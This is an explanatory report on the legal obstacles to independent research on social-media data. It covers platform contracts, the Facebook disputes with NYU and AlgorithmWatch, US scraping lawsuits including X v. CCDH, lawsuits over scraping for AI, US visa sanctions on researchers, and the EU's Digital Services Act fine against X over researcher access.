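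These rules especially hinder research on automated accounts. If a platform removes a bot network, a team that follows the contract must delete the posts it was studying. It can keep aggregate counts, but nobody else can check how it identified the bots. Letting researchers keep secure copies of posts from accounts the platform has banned for manipulation would solve much of this problem without exposing ordinary users.

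Companies also reserve the right to check what researchers do with the data. X's developer rules require users to help X verify compliance, which may include giving it access to their service and related materials. Meta's Platform Terms, which govern its ordinary developer interfaces, allow audits of a developer's systems and records. For its research tools, Meta defines "Meta Data" as everything a researcher accesses through them, which includes public posts that anyone could read on Facebook. Some oversight is reasonable after the Cambridge Analytica affair, but a company that inspects a research team's files may learn what the team is about to publish about the company.

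Some platform contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's legal costs and losses. TikTok's general US terms require users to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use of the platform, including lawyers' fees, and X's developer contract also contains an indemnity. State law bars many American public universities from making such an open-ended promise, so their researchers may have to negotiate an exception before starting work.

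### Account suspensions and threat letters

A platform can enforce its terms without going to court. It can close an account immediately, and X's US terms allow it to do so for any reason or none, to the extent the law permits. It can also send a letter demanding that a project stop, which costs little and prevents the recipient from later claiming not to have known the terms. Reddit (2025) relied on such a letter in its lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, arguing that Perplexity knew from it that Reddit prohibited unlicensed commercial use of its content. Perplexity is a business with its own lawyers, but Facebook has used similar pressure against academics and a small non-profit group.

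Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University (NYU) ran the Ad Observatory, a project on political advertising. Thousands of volunteers installed its browser extension, Ad Observer, which copied the ads Facebook showed them and Facebook's explanation for showing each one. Facebook's public archive of political ads did not contain that targeting information. In October 2020, less than three weeks before the US presidential election, Facebook sent a letter demanding that the team shut down the extension and delete the data, but the team refused.

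On 3 August 2021, in a dispute over one tool, Facebook disabled the researchers' personal accounts, along with the project's pages and apps. This also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and to the interface for Facebook's ad archive, which stopped other studies that used only Facebook's approved channels, including research on vaccine misinformation.

Facebook said the extension collected information about people who had never installed it or agreed to take part. It also cited the privacy programme required by a 2019 order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names appeared on the ads they had paid to show. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends. Two days after the suspensions, an FTC official wrote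 to Facebook that the order did not prevent it from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook acknowledged that the order had not forced it to disable the accounts. Its privacy argument was weak here, because advertisers who pay to reach the public have little claim to anonymity.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit group in Berlin, used a similar method to study Instagram. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on that recorded the posts in their feeds. The group compared what selected accounts had published with what Instagram showed their followers. In an early analysis, pictures of bare-chested men and of women in swimwear or underwear made up 21% of the posts the selected accounts published but 30% of those in volunteers' feeds. Only 26 volunteers took part in that analysis, and Facebook called the research flawed. With the larger project,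 the group tried to collect enough feeds for a firmer result.

In May 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke its ban on automated collection. It also said the project breached EU data-protection law, because volunteers' feeds contained posts by people who had not consented. This objection was more serious than the one Facebook raised against NYU, since an Instagram feed can include a friend's private photographs. AlgorithmWatch answered that it deleted such data as soon as the data reached its server, and that anyone could check this in the add-on's published code.

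According to AlgorithmWatch, Facebook warned that it would move to a "more formal engagement" if the two could not resolve the matter. The group took this as a threat to sue. Facebook denied making a threat and said it had wanted to help the project comply so that the research could continue. AlgorithmWatch decided it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, so it ended the project in July 2021 and deleted the data it had collected.

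## United States lawsuits over scraping and research

AlgorithmWatch gave up before any judge had considered whether Facebook was right. American courts have decided several similar disputes, and researchers have done better in them than the platforms' terms of service would suggest. But each ruling covers only some kinds of legal claim. If a university team scrapes X, prosecutors might treat that as a computer crime, and X might sue for breach of contract and for bypassing a technical block. Defeating one claim does not protect the team from the others.

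### Computer-crime law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal anti-hacking law from the 1980s, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. A company that has lost at least $5,000 within a year can also sue under the Act. Researchers have mainly wanted to know whether breaking a website's terms counts as unauthorised access, since that could make opening a sockpuppet account a crime.

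In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), computer scientists at Northeastern University asked a federal court in Washington to decide whether breaking a website's terms of service is a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). They planned to test whether hiring websites discriminated by race or sex by creating false profiles of job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms banned. Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms does not violate the CFAA. He reasoned that private companies could otherwise create crimes by writing them into documents that few people read. He then dismissed the case as moot because the researchers' plan was legal under the CFAA.

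The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had agreed to look up a licence plate in a police database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but prosecutors argued that he exceeded that access by using it for an improper purpose. The Court disagreed by six votes to three, holding that people exceed their access only when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, whatever their reason for looking. It did not decide whether a contract can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can, so the ruling leaves unclear whether researchers violate the Act by scraping a site after agreeing not to.

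The third case, *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, involved public pages. hiQ Labs scraped LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might be about to leave, and in 2017 LinkedIn demanded that it stop. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, ruled for hiQ in 2019 and again in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. It found that the CFAA probably does not apply to pages that anyone can open without a password, because nothing restricts access to them. The ruling upheld a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied. Courts outside the circuit need not follow the ruling.

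Researchers who collect data from behind a login have less protection. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held a company liable under the CFAA for accessing Facebook accounts after Facebook had sent it a letter telling it to stop and blocked its IP addresses, even though the account owners had given permission. A data-donation project that logs in to volunteers' accounts from a university server would look similar enough to raise concern. A browser extension that copies what a volunteer is already viewing is easier to defend because the volunteer opens the page.

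Criminal charges are unlikely in either case. Under a 2022 Justice Department policy, neither breaking a site's terms nor creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites is enough for a CFAA charge. The policy does not prevent companies from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it.

### Contract and logged-out collection

hiQ's victory on computer-crime law did not save it. In November 2022 a district judge, Edward Chen, ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement, which hiQ had accepted, prohibited scraping and false accounts, and that hiQ had broken it. The next month hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn. By then it had largely ceased to operate. News coverage often presents the case as proof that scraping public data is legal in the United States, but the company that won the famous ruling ended up owing money for scraping.

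Researchers can avoid a contract claim if they never accepted the contract or if it does not cover what they did. Judge Chen ruled on the second ground in *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024. Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, had Facebook and Instagram accounts but collected public pages without logging in. Chen read Meta's terms as rules for people using an account. He reasoned that someone who reads a public page while logged out is in the same position as a visitor who never joined, so the terms did not forbid logged-out scraping. Meta had no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen also rejected Meta's argument that its ban on scraping still bound Bright Data after the company closed its accounts. Meta dropped the rest of the case a month later.

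The decision gives researchers only limited help. Chen interpreted the terms then in force, and Meta has since extended them to cover collection with or without a login. Logged-out visitors also see very little of Facebook, and none of the personalised feed needed to study ranking. If Reddit adopts the login-only site it has been testing, researchers will lose logged-out access there too.

### Copyright pre-emption

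X also sued Bright Data and lost, in part because of copyright law, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. Under the doctrine of pre-emption, a state-law claim, such as breach of contract, fails if it conflicts with a federal statute, such as the Copyright Act.

X's users own the copyright in their posts and give X a non-exclusive licence, which allows X to display a post but not to stop other people from copying it. In *X v. Bright Data* (May 2024), Judge William Alsup found that X was trying to use contract and other state-law claims to prevent copying that it could not prevent under copyright law. If X succeeded, it could charge for posts it did not own and forbid copying that counts as fair use. Alsup therefore held that federal law pre-empted the claims about scraping and selling posts. He dismissed X's separate claims about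 access to its systems because X had not plausibly alleged any damage. X then sought to amend its complaint to emphasise the load on its servers.

This reasoning would protect a non-commercial researcher at least as well as a data seller, and unlike Chen's ruling it does not depend on staying logged out. But other courts disagree about whether copyright law displaces contract claims. The Second Circuit, in New York, reached a similar result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), when a lyrics website tried to enforce its terms against copying. The Fifth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Texas, held in *Taquino v. Teledyne* (1990) that copyright law did not displace a claim for breach of contract. X's terms now require its American disputes to be heard in Texas. A researcher there could still use Alsup's argument, because he relied on a conflict with the purposes of copyright law,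 while *Taquino* dealt with the statute's express pre-emption clause. But the argument comes from a California court, and a Texas judge would weigh it against less supportive precedent.

Pre-emption also leaves users' copyright in their posts intact. Users could sue a researcher who republishes their posts in full for infringement, and the researcher would have to rely on fair use. Analysing posts and publishing only totals or short quotations carries much less risk.

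### X v. CCDH

X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is the closest American courts have come to deciding whether a platform can make a research group pay damages for scraping. CCDH is a non-profit that publishes reports on hate speech and misinformation and presses platforms and advertisers to act on them. In February 2023 it published *Toxic Twitter*, a report on ten accounts that Twitter had banned and Musk had reinstated. Its researchers collected 9,615 public tweets with SNScrape, a tool that uses the site's search function, and estimated that the ten accounts would bring Twitter up to $19 million a year in advertising revenue.

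X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) on 31 July 2023, alleging that CCDH had broken the scraping ban in the terms it accepted when it opened an account in 2019. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed the European Climate Foundation's login to Brandwatch, a company that licensed Twitter data and sold its customers tools to analyse it. CCDH was not a Brandwatch customer. According to X, at least eight advertisers had paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications, and at least five more had shelved planned campaigns. X demanded tens of millions of dollars for the lost revenue.

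In March 2024, Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed every claim against CCDH in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* and wrote that X had brought the case to punish the group for its speech. He applied California's anti-SLAPP ("strategic lawsuit against public participation") law, which lets defendants end weak lawsuits over public speech before the expensive exchange of evidence. X argued that the law did not apply because the suit was over data collection. Breyer answered that collecting data for a public report is a form of newsgathering, which the law also protects.

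#### Why the damages failed

A breach of contract claim requires a loss, and the only loss X claimed from the scraping was advertising revenue. Its lawyers conceded at the hearing that they had alleged no damages that X would have suffered if CCDH had collected the tweets but published nothing. Breyer rejected the claim on two separate grounds.

The first was contract law. In California, a party that breaks a contract owes damages only for losses that were foreseeable when it made the agreement. CCDH joined Twitter in 2019, three years before Musk bought it, when the company had rules intended to limit harmful content. Breyer found it implausible that CCDH could have foreseen then that a new owner would restore banned accounts, that CCDH would scrape their tweets, and that advertisers would leave after reading the results. X replied that its terms warned users that policies might change.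 Breyer called this an absurd extension of the law because it would make any future change foreseeable.

The second ground was the First Amendment. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker published a falsehood knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that such plaintiffs cannot avoid that burden by bringing a different kind of claim over a publication. Courts have since had to separate harm caused by a publication from harm caused by how someone obtained the material. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), a supermarket chain could not recover sales lost after journalists went undercover in its shops and broadcast what they filmed. Planned Parenthood, by contrast, recovered some of its costs from activists who secretly filmed its staff, because it would have had to improve its security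 whether or not they released the videos.

X's lost advertising revenue was similar to the supermarket's lost sales, because the advertisers reacted to the report and not to the scraping. X had not sued for defamation, so it could not recover this money even if it could document the full amount.

At the hearing, X proposed a different theory of damages. It said its staff had spent dozens of hours, perhaps more than a hundred, investigating the scraping, and that new defences had cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. These costs did not depend on publication, so they avoided the First Amendment problem. But Breyer found them implausible for such a small collection, because CCDH's report had already described its tool and sample, which left little to investigate. At X's current API price, 9,615 posts would cost about $48. Breyer refused to let X amend the contract claim.

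The Brandwatch claims also failed. Breyer relied on *Van Buren* for the rule that losses under the CFAA must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files. The data was stored on Brandwatch's servers, CCDH had not altered it, and X's spending on legal fees and internal inquiries did not count as such losses. He did not decide whether using a borrowed login was unauthorised access, so the decision does not establish that researchers may share passwords.

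#### What the ruling leaves open

Breyer never decided whether CCDH had broken the contract, or whether a scraping ban can be enforced against research. The Knight First Amendment Institute and two civil-liberties groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), urged the court to refuse, as a matter of public policy, to enforce an anti-scraping term that a company uses to punish speech in the public interest. That would protect the data collection itself, so it would help a researcher whose scraping caused some measurable cost. It would also require judges to decide which projects serve the public interest, which a company could contest at length.

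Researchers who repeat CCDH's methods today are in a weaker legal position than CCDH was. They will probably have accepted X's terms, which set liquidated damages for large-scale collection, and it will be harder for them to argue that X's losses were unforeseeable. A large project might also burden X's servers, which Breyer said could be a real harm. He contrasted CCDH's few thousand tweets with the millions of records that commercial scrapers take, and a study of an election might need millions too.

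California's anti-SLAPP law ended X's case without an exchange of evidence, but the Fifth Circuit ruled in *Klocke v. Watson* (2019) that the Texas equivalent does not apply in federal court. A researcher sued in federal court in Texas could therefore spend much longer defending against a claim that eventually fails. The researcher could still raise the First Amendment argument, but a Texas judge would not have to agree with Breyer about how far it reaches.

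#### The appeal

X appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2024), the same three civil-liberties organisations, the ACLU, EFF and Knight First Amendment Institute, asked the court to uphold the dismissal. At oral argument in 2026, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*, one judge questioned X's contract damages and another doubted that anyone could be liable for publishing true information. Judges' questions do not reliably predict their votes. No decision is known as of early December 2026, more than three years after X sued.

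If the Ninth Circuit affirms on the First Amendment ground, federal trial courts in nine states will have to follow it. If the court relies only on what CCDH could have foreseen in 2019, the decision will help CCDH but few others.

X also sued Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog, in both Texas and Ireland after the group reported on advertisements appearing beside neo-Nazi posts. The Irish case is for defamation, and Irish law generally requires the publisher to prove that a damaging statement is true. A judge in California ordered X to stop the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to object (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A research group with readers in Europe therefore cannot rely on the First Amendment alone.

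### Lawsuits over scraping for AI

Since 2025, Reddit and Google have sued companies that scrape their pages to train AI models or supply AI search tools. None of the defendants is a researcher, but the plaintiffs are testing legal theories that could also apply to academics. The descriptions below are allegations from the plaintiffs' complaints, not court findings.

| Lawsuit | Filed | Where | Alleged conduct | Main claims |
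|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit v. Anthropic | June 2025 | California state court | Copying Reddit pages to train the Claude models | Breach of contract, trespass, unfair competition |
| Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others | October 2025 | Federal court in New York | Taking Reddit posts from Google's search results | Circumvention, unfair competition |
| Google v. SerpApi | December 2025 | Federal court in California | Disguising automated searches as human ones and selling the results | Circumvention |

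Reddit's case against Anthropic relies on the older legal theories. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots accessed the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them, and that Anthropic broke the user agreement by exploiting posts commercially without a licence. Anthropic's natural defence is that Reddit is using a contract to control posts its users own, an argument that worked for Bright Data. A ruling for Reddit based on commercial exploitation would not affect university studies, but a ruling that anyone who loads a page accepts Reddit's terms would, because those terms forbid all unauthorised scraping, including for research.

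The two cases against SerpApi, a company that sells search results as data, rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which makes it illegal to circumvent a technological measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Film studios and software companies have used it against tools that break the encryption on discs and programs. Google says that SearchGuard, its system for distinguishing people from bots, is such a measure, and that SerpApi defeats it by making automated requests look human.

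Reddit applies the same theory to Google's defences. It says the scrapers could not get past Reddit's own blocks, so they took its posts from Google's results. To show this, Reddit created a test post that only Google's crawler could find. It alleges that the content appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

This theory appeals to platforms for two reasons. Section 1201 is a federal law, so the pre-emption argument that defeated X does not apply. Section 1201 also lets anyone injured by the circumvention sue, so a platform may be able to sue over posts it does not own.

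The main weakness in Reddit's and Google's argument is that anyone can read the material. Google shows its results to every human visitor and tries to keep out only machines. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a lock on a house's back door does not control access if the front door has no lock. Reddit and Google have to persuade the courts that a system can control access to a page by excluding only machines. The same objection helped hiQ, whose lawyers argued that a public profile has no gate.

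If the theory succeeds, researchers would have few legal grounds to distinguish themselves from SerpApi. Civil liability under section 1201 does not require a commercial motive. Fair use may not help, because the Second Circuit, which covers New York, and the Ninth Circuit have both treated circumvention as a separate wrong from copying. An exemption lets academics bypass locks on films and e-books for text and data mining, but it requires lawfully acquired copies and would probably not cover a scraped feed. Statutory damages run from $200 to $2,500 for each act. If an academic sent Google 10,000 disguised queries to see how its AI summaries describe a candidate, and a court counted each query as one act, the minimum damages would be $2 million.

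The law gives universities some relief. A court must waive damages for a non-profit educational institution that proves it had no reason to think it was breaking the law, although a threat letter would make that hard to prove. Criminal penalties require a commercial purpose and do not apply to such institutions. A trial court ruling would bind only the parties, but an appeals court ruling would set the rule for every researcher in its region. Judges could limit the harm to research by holding that section 1201 does not protect pages open to any human reader. Platforms could still sue over server load or illegal copying where they can prove it.

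### Whether lawsuits deter research

No court in these cases has ordered a researcher to pay damages, but the risk of a lawsuit can still stop a project, as it did at AlgorithmWatch. The best-known figures come from a survey that the Coalition for Independent Technology Research ran in 2023, two months after X sued CCDH. Dang reported the detailed counts for Reuters. Of 167 respondents, 104 (62%) were concerned about possible legal action over their findings or their use of data. Of the more than 100 disrupted projects, researchers had cancelled 30, while 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to another platform. Another 47 projects were continuing.

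These numbers show widespread worry but do not measure how many projects the lawsuit stopped. Most respondents blamed the API changes for cancelling or pausing their work, and X had introduced its new prices only four months before it sued. One researcher studying how X users discuss rape moved the project elsewhere because of the legal risk and doubts about the quality of data collected without the API. A researcher with the same worries but free API access might have stayed. The respondents were also self-selected, and the Coalition had no earlier survey for comparison.

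Better evidence would come from following the same researchers over time and recording which projects their universities' lawyers rejected and why. Comparing projects that need scraping with projects that don't would also help, because higher API prices and fear of lawsuits should affect the two kinds of project differently.

A lawsuit can burden defendants for years even if they win. Two activists sued members of the Election Integrity Partnership, a group of researchers who tracked false claims about the 2020 US election, and accused them of running a mass-censorship programme. A judge in Louisiana dismissed the case in 2026, after three years. One of the plaintiffs appealed, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 24 November. DiResta (2026), one of the defendants, writes in *Happy Thanksgiving! We beat Stephen Miller in court* that the plaintiffs had found no evidence even after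 obtaining the documents they demanded.

According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026), a House of Representatives subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, which helped lead that partnership, on the theory that its research was itself censorship. Under the combined pressure of that inquiry and private lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and its leaders and closed before the result. The congressional demands make it impossible to say how much the lawsuits contributed, but the closure shows that winning in court does not guarantee a defendant institution's survival.

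### The visa restrictions of December 2025

The US government has also used immigration law against people who study platforms. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would deny visas to foreigners responsible for, or complicit in, censoring Americans. An internal memorandum gave examples that involve government powers, such as fining platforms, threatening to arrest people for posts on American services, and demanding private user data to check compliance with content rules.

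In December the State Department extended the policy to people without such powers. A cable told consular officials to examine applicants for H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire foreign specialists, for work in fact-checking, content moderation, or combating misinformation. Officials who found such work were to seek grounds for refusing the visa. On 5 December the European Commission fined X about $140 million under the DSA, which Rubio called an attack on the American people. On 23 December he barred five Europeans from the United States:

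- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, who had warned Musk of penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, the chief executive of CCDH
- Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, which rated news sites for their risk of spreading disinformation
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German organisation that helps targets of online abuse to have posts removed and to seek legal redress

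Rubio said they had led "organized efforts to coerce American platforms to censor, demonetize, and suppress American viewpoints". The charge of coercion makes some sense for Breton, who had spoken for an institution that could impose fines, but it is much weaker for Ahmed and Melford. Their organisations published research and ratings and tried to persuade companies to act on them, but the companies were free to refuse.

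Ahmed faced the most immediate consequences because he was a permanent resident of the United States. Rubio had declared him deportable on 19 December without telling him. Ahmed sued in New York on 24 December, claiming that the government was violating the Constitution and immigration law by punishing him for his research and advocacy. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that Judge Vernon Broderick issued a temporary order the next day that prevented the government from detaining him.

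The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, whose roughly 500 members include CCDH and the Global Disinformation Index, challenged the policy as a whole in March 2026. The government argued that no single policy existed, only a visa rule and separate decisions about individuals. Judge James Boasberg of the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that argument, partly because a senior State Department official had told Congress that Ahmed was a target of "our recent 3C sanctions policy", a reference to the section of immigration law behind the visa rule. On 14 July he suspended the policy until the case ends. He found that it probably violated the First Amendment by penalising research and advocacy for the viewpoint they expressed.

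The suspension applies to everyone, including people outside the Coalition. But Boasberg did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation, or require the government to admit foreign officials who use state power to suppress speech in America. He also refused the Coalition's request for a broad order against retaliation because he found no concrete threat once he had suspended the policy. The decision is preliminary, and a higher court could reverse it.

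The case also produced evidence of how researchers had responded. Foreign members living in the United States skipped the Coalition's 2025 summit in Berlin because they feared border officials would not let them back in. Others asked the Coalition to remove their names from its website or refused to sign its report on the state of the field. Emma Briant, a British academic at the University of Notre Dame, said she had censored her own writing and speaking. The Coalition suspended its events in the United States and shelved planned workshops on data access.

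The government dismissed the reported effects as anxiety and lower attendance at events. The accounts come from the plaintiff organisation and its witnesses, and they describe withdrawal from travel, public speaking and joint work more often than abandoned studies. But the fear had a clearer basis than the fear of an X lawsuit in 2023, because Rubio had already acted against the heads of two member organisations and the State Department had said it was ready to add more names.

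## The European right to publicly accessible data and its enforcement

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a claim to platforms' data, while American law gives them only some defences if a platform sues them. Article 40(12) requires very large online platforms and search engines to give qualifying researchers access to data that is publicly accessible on their services. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services count as very large, using a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. For X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, the duty began in late August 2023, a few months after X closed its free academic programme.

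### Who qualifies, and for what research

Researchers apply for public data directly to the platform, which decides whether they qualify. Article 40(4) covers non-public data through a separate procedure run by national regulators. The right to public data expressly extends beyond universities to researchers at non-profit bodies, so a fact-checking charity can apply. According to the European Commission's ruling against X, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), applicants need no affiliation and may work outside the EU, as long as they study risks inside it.

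Researchers must use the data solely for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding "systemic risks" in the EU. Article 34 lists four categories of risk: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, including gender-based violence. A risk can come from a platform's design, such as its recommender system, or from how people use the platform. A study of whether X's algorithm favours one party would therefore qualify, as would a study of a bot network that X did not create.

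Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the research, show that they can keep the data secure and protect personal information, and explain why they need data for the period they request. A team studying an election can easily justify requesting posts about it from three months before the vote to three months after, but a request for ten years of posts on every subject would be hard to justify.

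Researchers who want non-public data must also belong to a research organisation and make their results public. Article 40(12), which covers public data, omits both requirements. The Commission infers that researchers may use public data for exploratory work, for example to prepare a request for non-public data.

### What counts as publicly accessible

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", but Recital 98, in the law's explanatory preamble, gives examples such as the numbers of views, reactions, shares and comments on content from public pages, groups and figures. Platforms must supply data in real time where technically possible.

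Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, propose that publicly accessible data should include every post a platform recommends to users, along with all the accompanying data it sends to their devices. Platforms define the term more narrowly. Meta, for example, excludes Instagram accounts with too few followers from its research tool, and it has changed its definition of public content three times since launching the tool.

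The broad definition is easier to defend for posts than for the data that accompanies them. A platform would struggle to argue that a post is private after recommending it to strangers. But Article 40(12) covers only data accessible in the platform's "online interface", and some of the accompanying data, such as a label recording a moderation decision, may reach a phone without appearing on the screen.

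Even under the broad definition, researchers studying a European dispute like the one over Lula's reach could use Article 40(12) only to obtain the posts and public counts, not to find out which voters had missed which posts.

### Applying to X

X's procedure is the best documented because the Commission obtained the company's internal records. These records cover applications from November 2023, when X first published a form for researchers, to 8 May 2024.

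Applicants filled in an online form about their organisation, funding, independence, security measures and the data they needed. X sent no automatic receipt or copy of the answers. About a week later, applicants received either a refusal or a notice that X was reviewing the request. Those who passed this first screening had to answer more questions and had two weeks for each reply. X sometimes took more than a month to respond. Three employees handled the applications alongside other duties.

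X usually rejected applications with a standard email that named a condition but did not explain how the application had failed to meet it, and it did not monitor replies. Successful applicants received about six months of free API access, limited to one million posts a month. That was a tenth of the old academic allowance and about 0.01% of monthly posts at 2023 volumes.

By 8 May 2024, X had approved 12 applications and refused 243, an approval rate of 4.7%. In 123 of the refusals, X told applicants that they did not appear to be using the data solely for research on systemic risks in the EU.

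The DSA40 Data Access Collaboratory, a project of the European New School of Digital Studies and the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, compares platforms using a tracker where researchers report their own applications for data. Its figures and the platforms' reports suggest that X has refused about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters.

The difference between the two companies is probably too large to be explained by how the data were reported, but the exact shares are unreliable because researchers choose whether to report to the tracker, and those with a grievance may be more willing to do so. X also objected that an April 2024 report based on the tracker gave no sample size and did not consider whether the applications had been deficient. The European Commission accepted that the report's sample might be small and biased, but X's own records supported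 the Commission's criticism of the company's standard refusals. Those records show a 95% refusal rate, which is higher than the tracker's. The tracker may cover a later period in which X approved more requests, or it may be missing people who gave up after a quick refusal. TikTok's approval rate does not show how much useful data the approved teams obtained.

### The decision against X

The Commission opened its investigation of X in December 2023 and sent the company preliminary findings in July 2024. On 5 December 2025 it imposed a fine of €120 million, the first under the DSA. EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)* breaks the fine down into €45 million for misleading users with paid "verified" checkmarks, €40 million for denying researchers data, and €35 million for a defective public archive of advertisements.

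The public first saw the full reasoning on 28 January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the decision that it said it had obtained by subpoena. The Commission later published the 181-page decision itself, according to MLex's *X's EU digital services law fine decision published*. The Commission had consulted more than 20 researchers and experts and read X's internal files on refused applications. Outsiders can follow its argument but cannot check much of the evidence, because the Commission treats the underlying records as confidential, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*.

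#### Fees

From late August to early November 2023, researchers who wanted data from X had to buy commercial API access. X replied that they could have asked for free access through a general email address for questions about EU rules. Nobody did, and the Commission found that X had never told researchers about this option. X received 151 applications in the two months after it published its application form.

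X also argued that the DSA does not forbid fees and that researchers often have grants to pay for data. The Commission answered that under the DSA platforms "shall give" access, which ordinarily means without payment. It added that even if the law allowed a fee, it could cover only the cost of providing the data, whereas X charged researchers its commercial price. The grant X cited as an example would have paid for a month and a half of access at $5,000 a month. The Commission's argument about the size of the fee makes the finding harder to overturn, because a court could accept modest fees and still rule that X's were unlawful.

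The Commission overstated one piece of evidence when it wrote that more than a hundred projects had ceased or been cancelled after X introduced its prices. In the 2023 survey it cited, run by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, most of those projects had only stalled or moved to another platform.

#### Eligibility

X read the word "solely" strictly. It argued that the data must directly and exclusively serve the study of systemic risks in the EU, and that researchers studying false information had to show a link to X's own algorithms or structure. On this reading, someone tracking a foreign propaganda campaign on X would not qualify without also studying how X had amplified it.

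The Commission rejected that reading because Article 34 also covers risks that arise from how people use a service. It interpreted "solely" as a limit on what researchers do with the data. They may not use it for another purpose, such as training a commercial AI model, but they may collect posts from outside the EU if this helps them understand a risk inside the EU. For example, a team could compare bot activity in American and European elections. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, welcome this reading but point out that the Commission left open how far everything a team produces from the data must also contribute to understanding risks in the EU.

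The Commission examined four refusals in detail. One project had EU funding and had already obtained data from other very large platforms under the same article. In another case, X's staff recorded no reason before sending the standard refusal. X objected that the Commission had deliberately picked its weakest decisions, and four cases chosen this way cannot show how many of the 243 refusals were wrong. But X defended the same strict test in its reply, and that test would exclude whole fields of research however carefully staff applied it.

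X had also rejected two applicants because their institutions were outside the EU, arguing that keeping data in Europe reduced privacy risks. The Commission found no such restriction in the law and noted that X sold API access to customers outside the EU.

#### Privacy and legal uncertainty

X argued that the EU had given it no guidance, and the Commission had not yet adopted detailed rules on researcher access. X also said it had to protect users from people who might pose as researchers while working for businesses or hostile governments. Large collections of public posts can indeed reveal sensitive information about people, including posts they have since deleted.

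The Commission answered that the detailed rules concerned other parts of Article 40, and that Article 40(12) applied without them. X's conduct also weakened its privacy argument. A hostile government could buy the same data from X that it refused to give researchers, and X's standard refusal email invited applicants to consider the paid versions. Few of its refusals mentioned privacy or security. X could still refuse an applicant whose security plans were poor, since the article makes adequate protection a condition of access.

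#### Delays and quotas

X approved no applicants before 26 January 2024, almost five months after the duty began. The Commission found that this broke the requirement to give access "without undue delay". It also objected to X's limit of one million posts a month. X replied that some applicants had asked for less and that other platforms set stricter limits. The Commission answered that a limit is unlawful when it prevents a qualifying project from getting the data it needs, whatever other projects need. One researcher had asked for a higher limit in March 2024 and, judging by the correspondence X submitted that September, still had no decision.

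The Commission dropped some of its preliminary criticisms. It accepted that an initial six-month period did not break the law in itself, because X could extend it. It also decided that the inconvenient form and the intrusive questions about an organisation's board and shareholders were not relevant to establishing a breach, although it still considered the questions unusual.

#### Scraping

The ruling on scraping could help researchers most, because they cannot study a recommender system through X's API. To see how the feed responds to a user, they need sockpuppet accounts or a similar method. They also need independently collected data to check whether the API's results are complete, and X admitted that its API did not include every kind of public data.

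The Commission ruled that X may not apply its scraping ban to researchers who qualify under Article 40(12), or make them ask permission first. It relied on the duty to give access and on recital 98, under which platforms "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using public data.

X replied that Article 40(12) creates a right to receive data from a platform, but not to scrape it. It pointed out that when EU lawmakers wanted to allow text and data mining under copyright law, they wrote a specific exception. It also warned of overloaded servers, fake accounts, privacy violations and lost API sales, and said that being forced to allow scraping interferes with its property and its freedom to do business.

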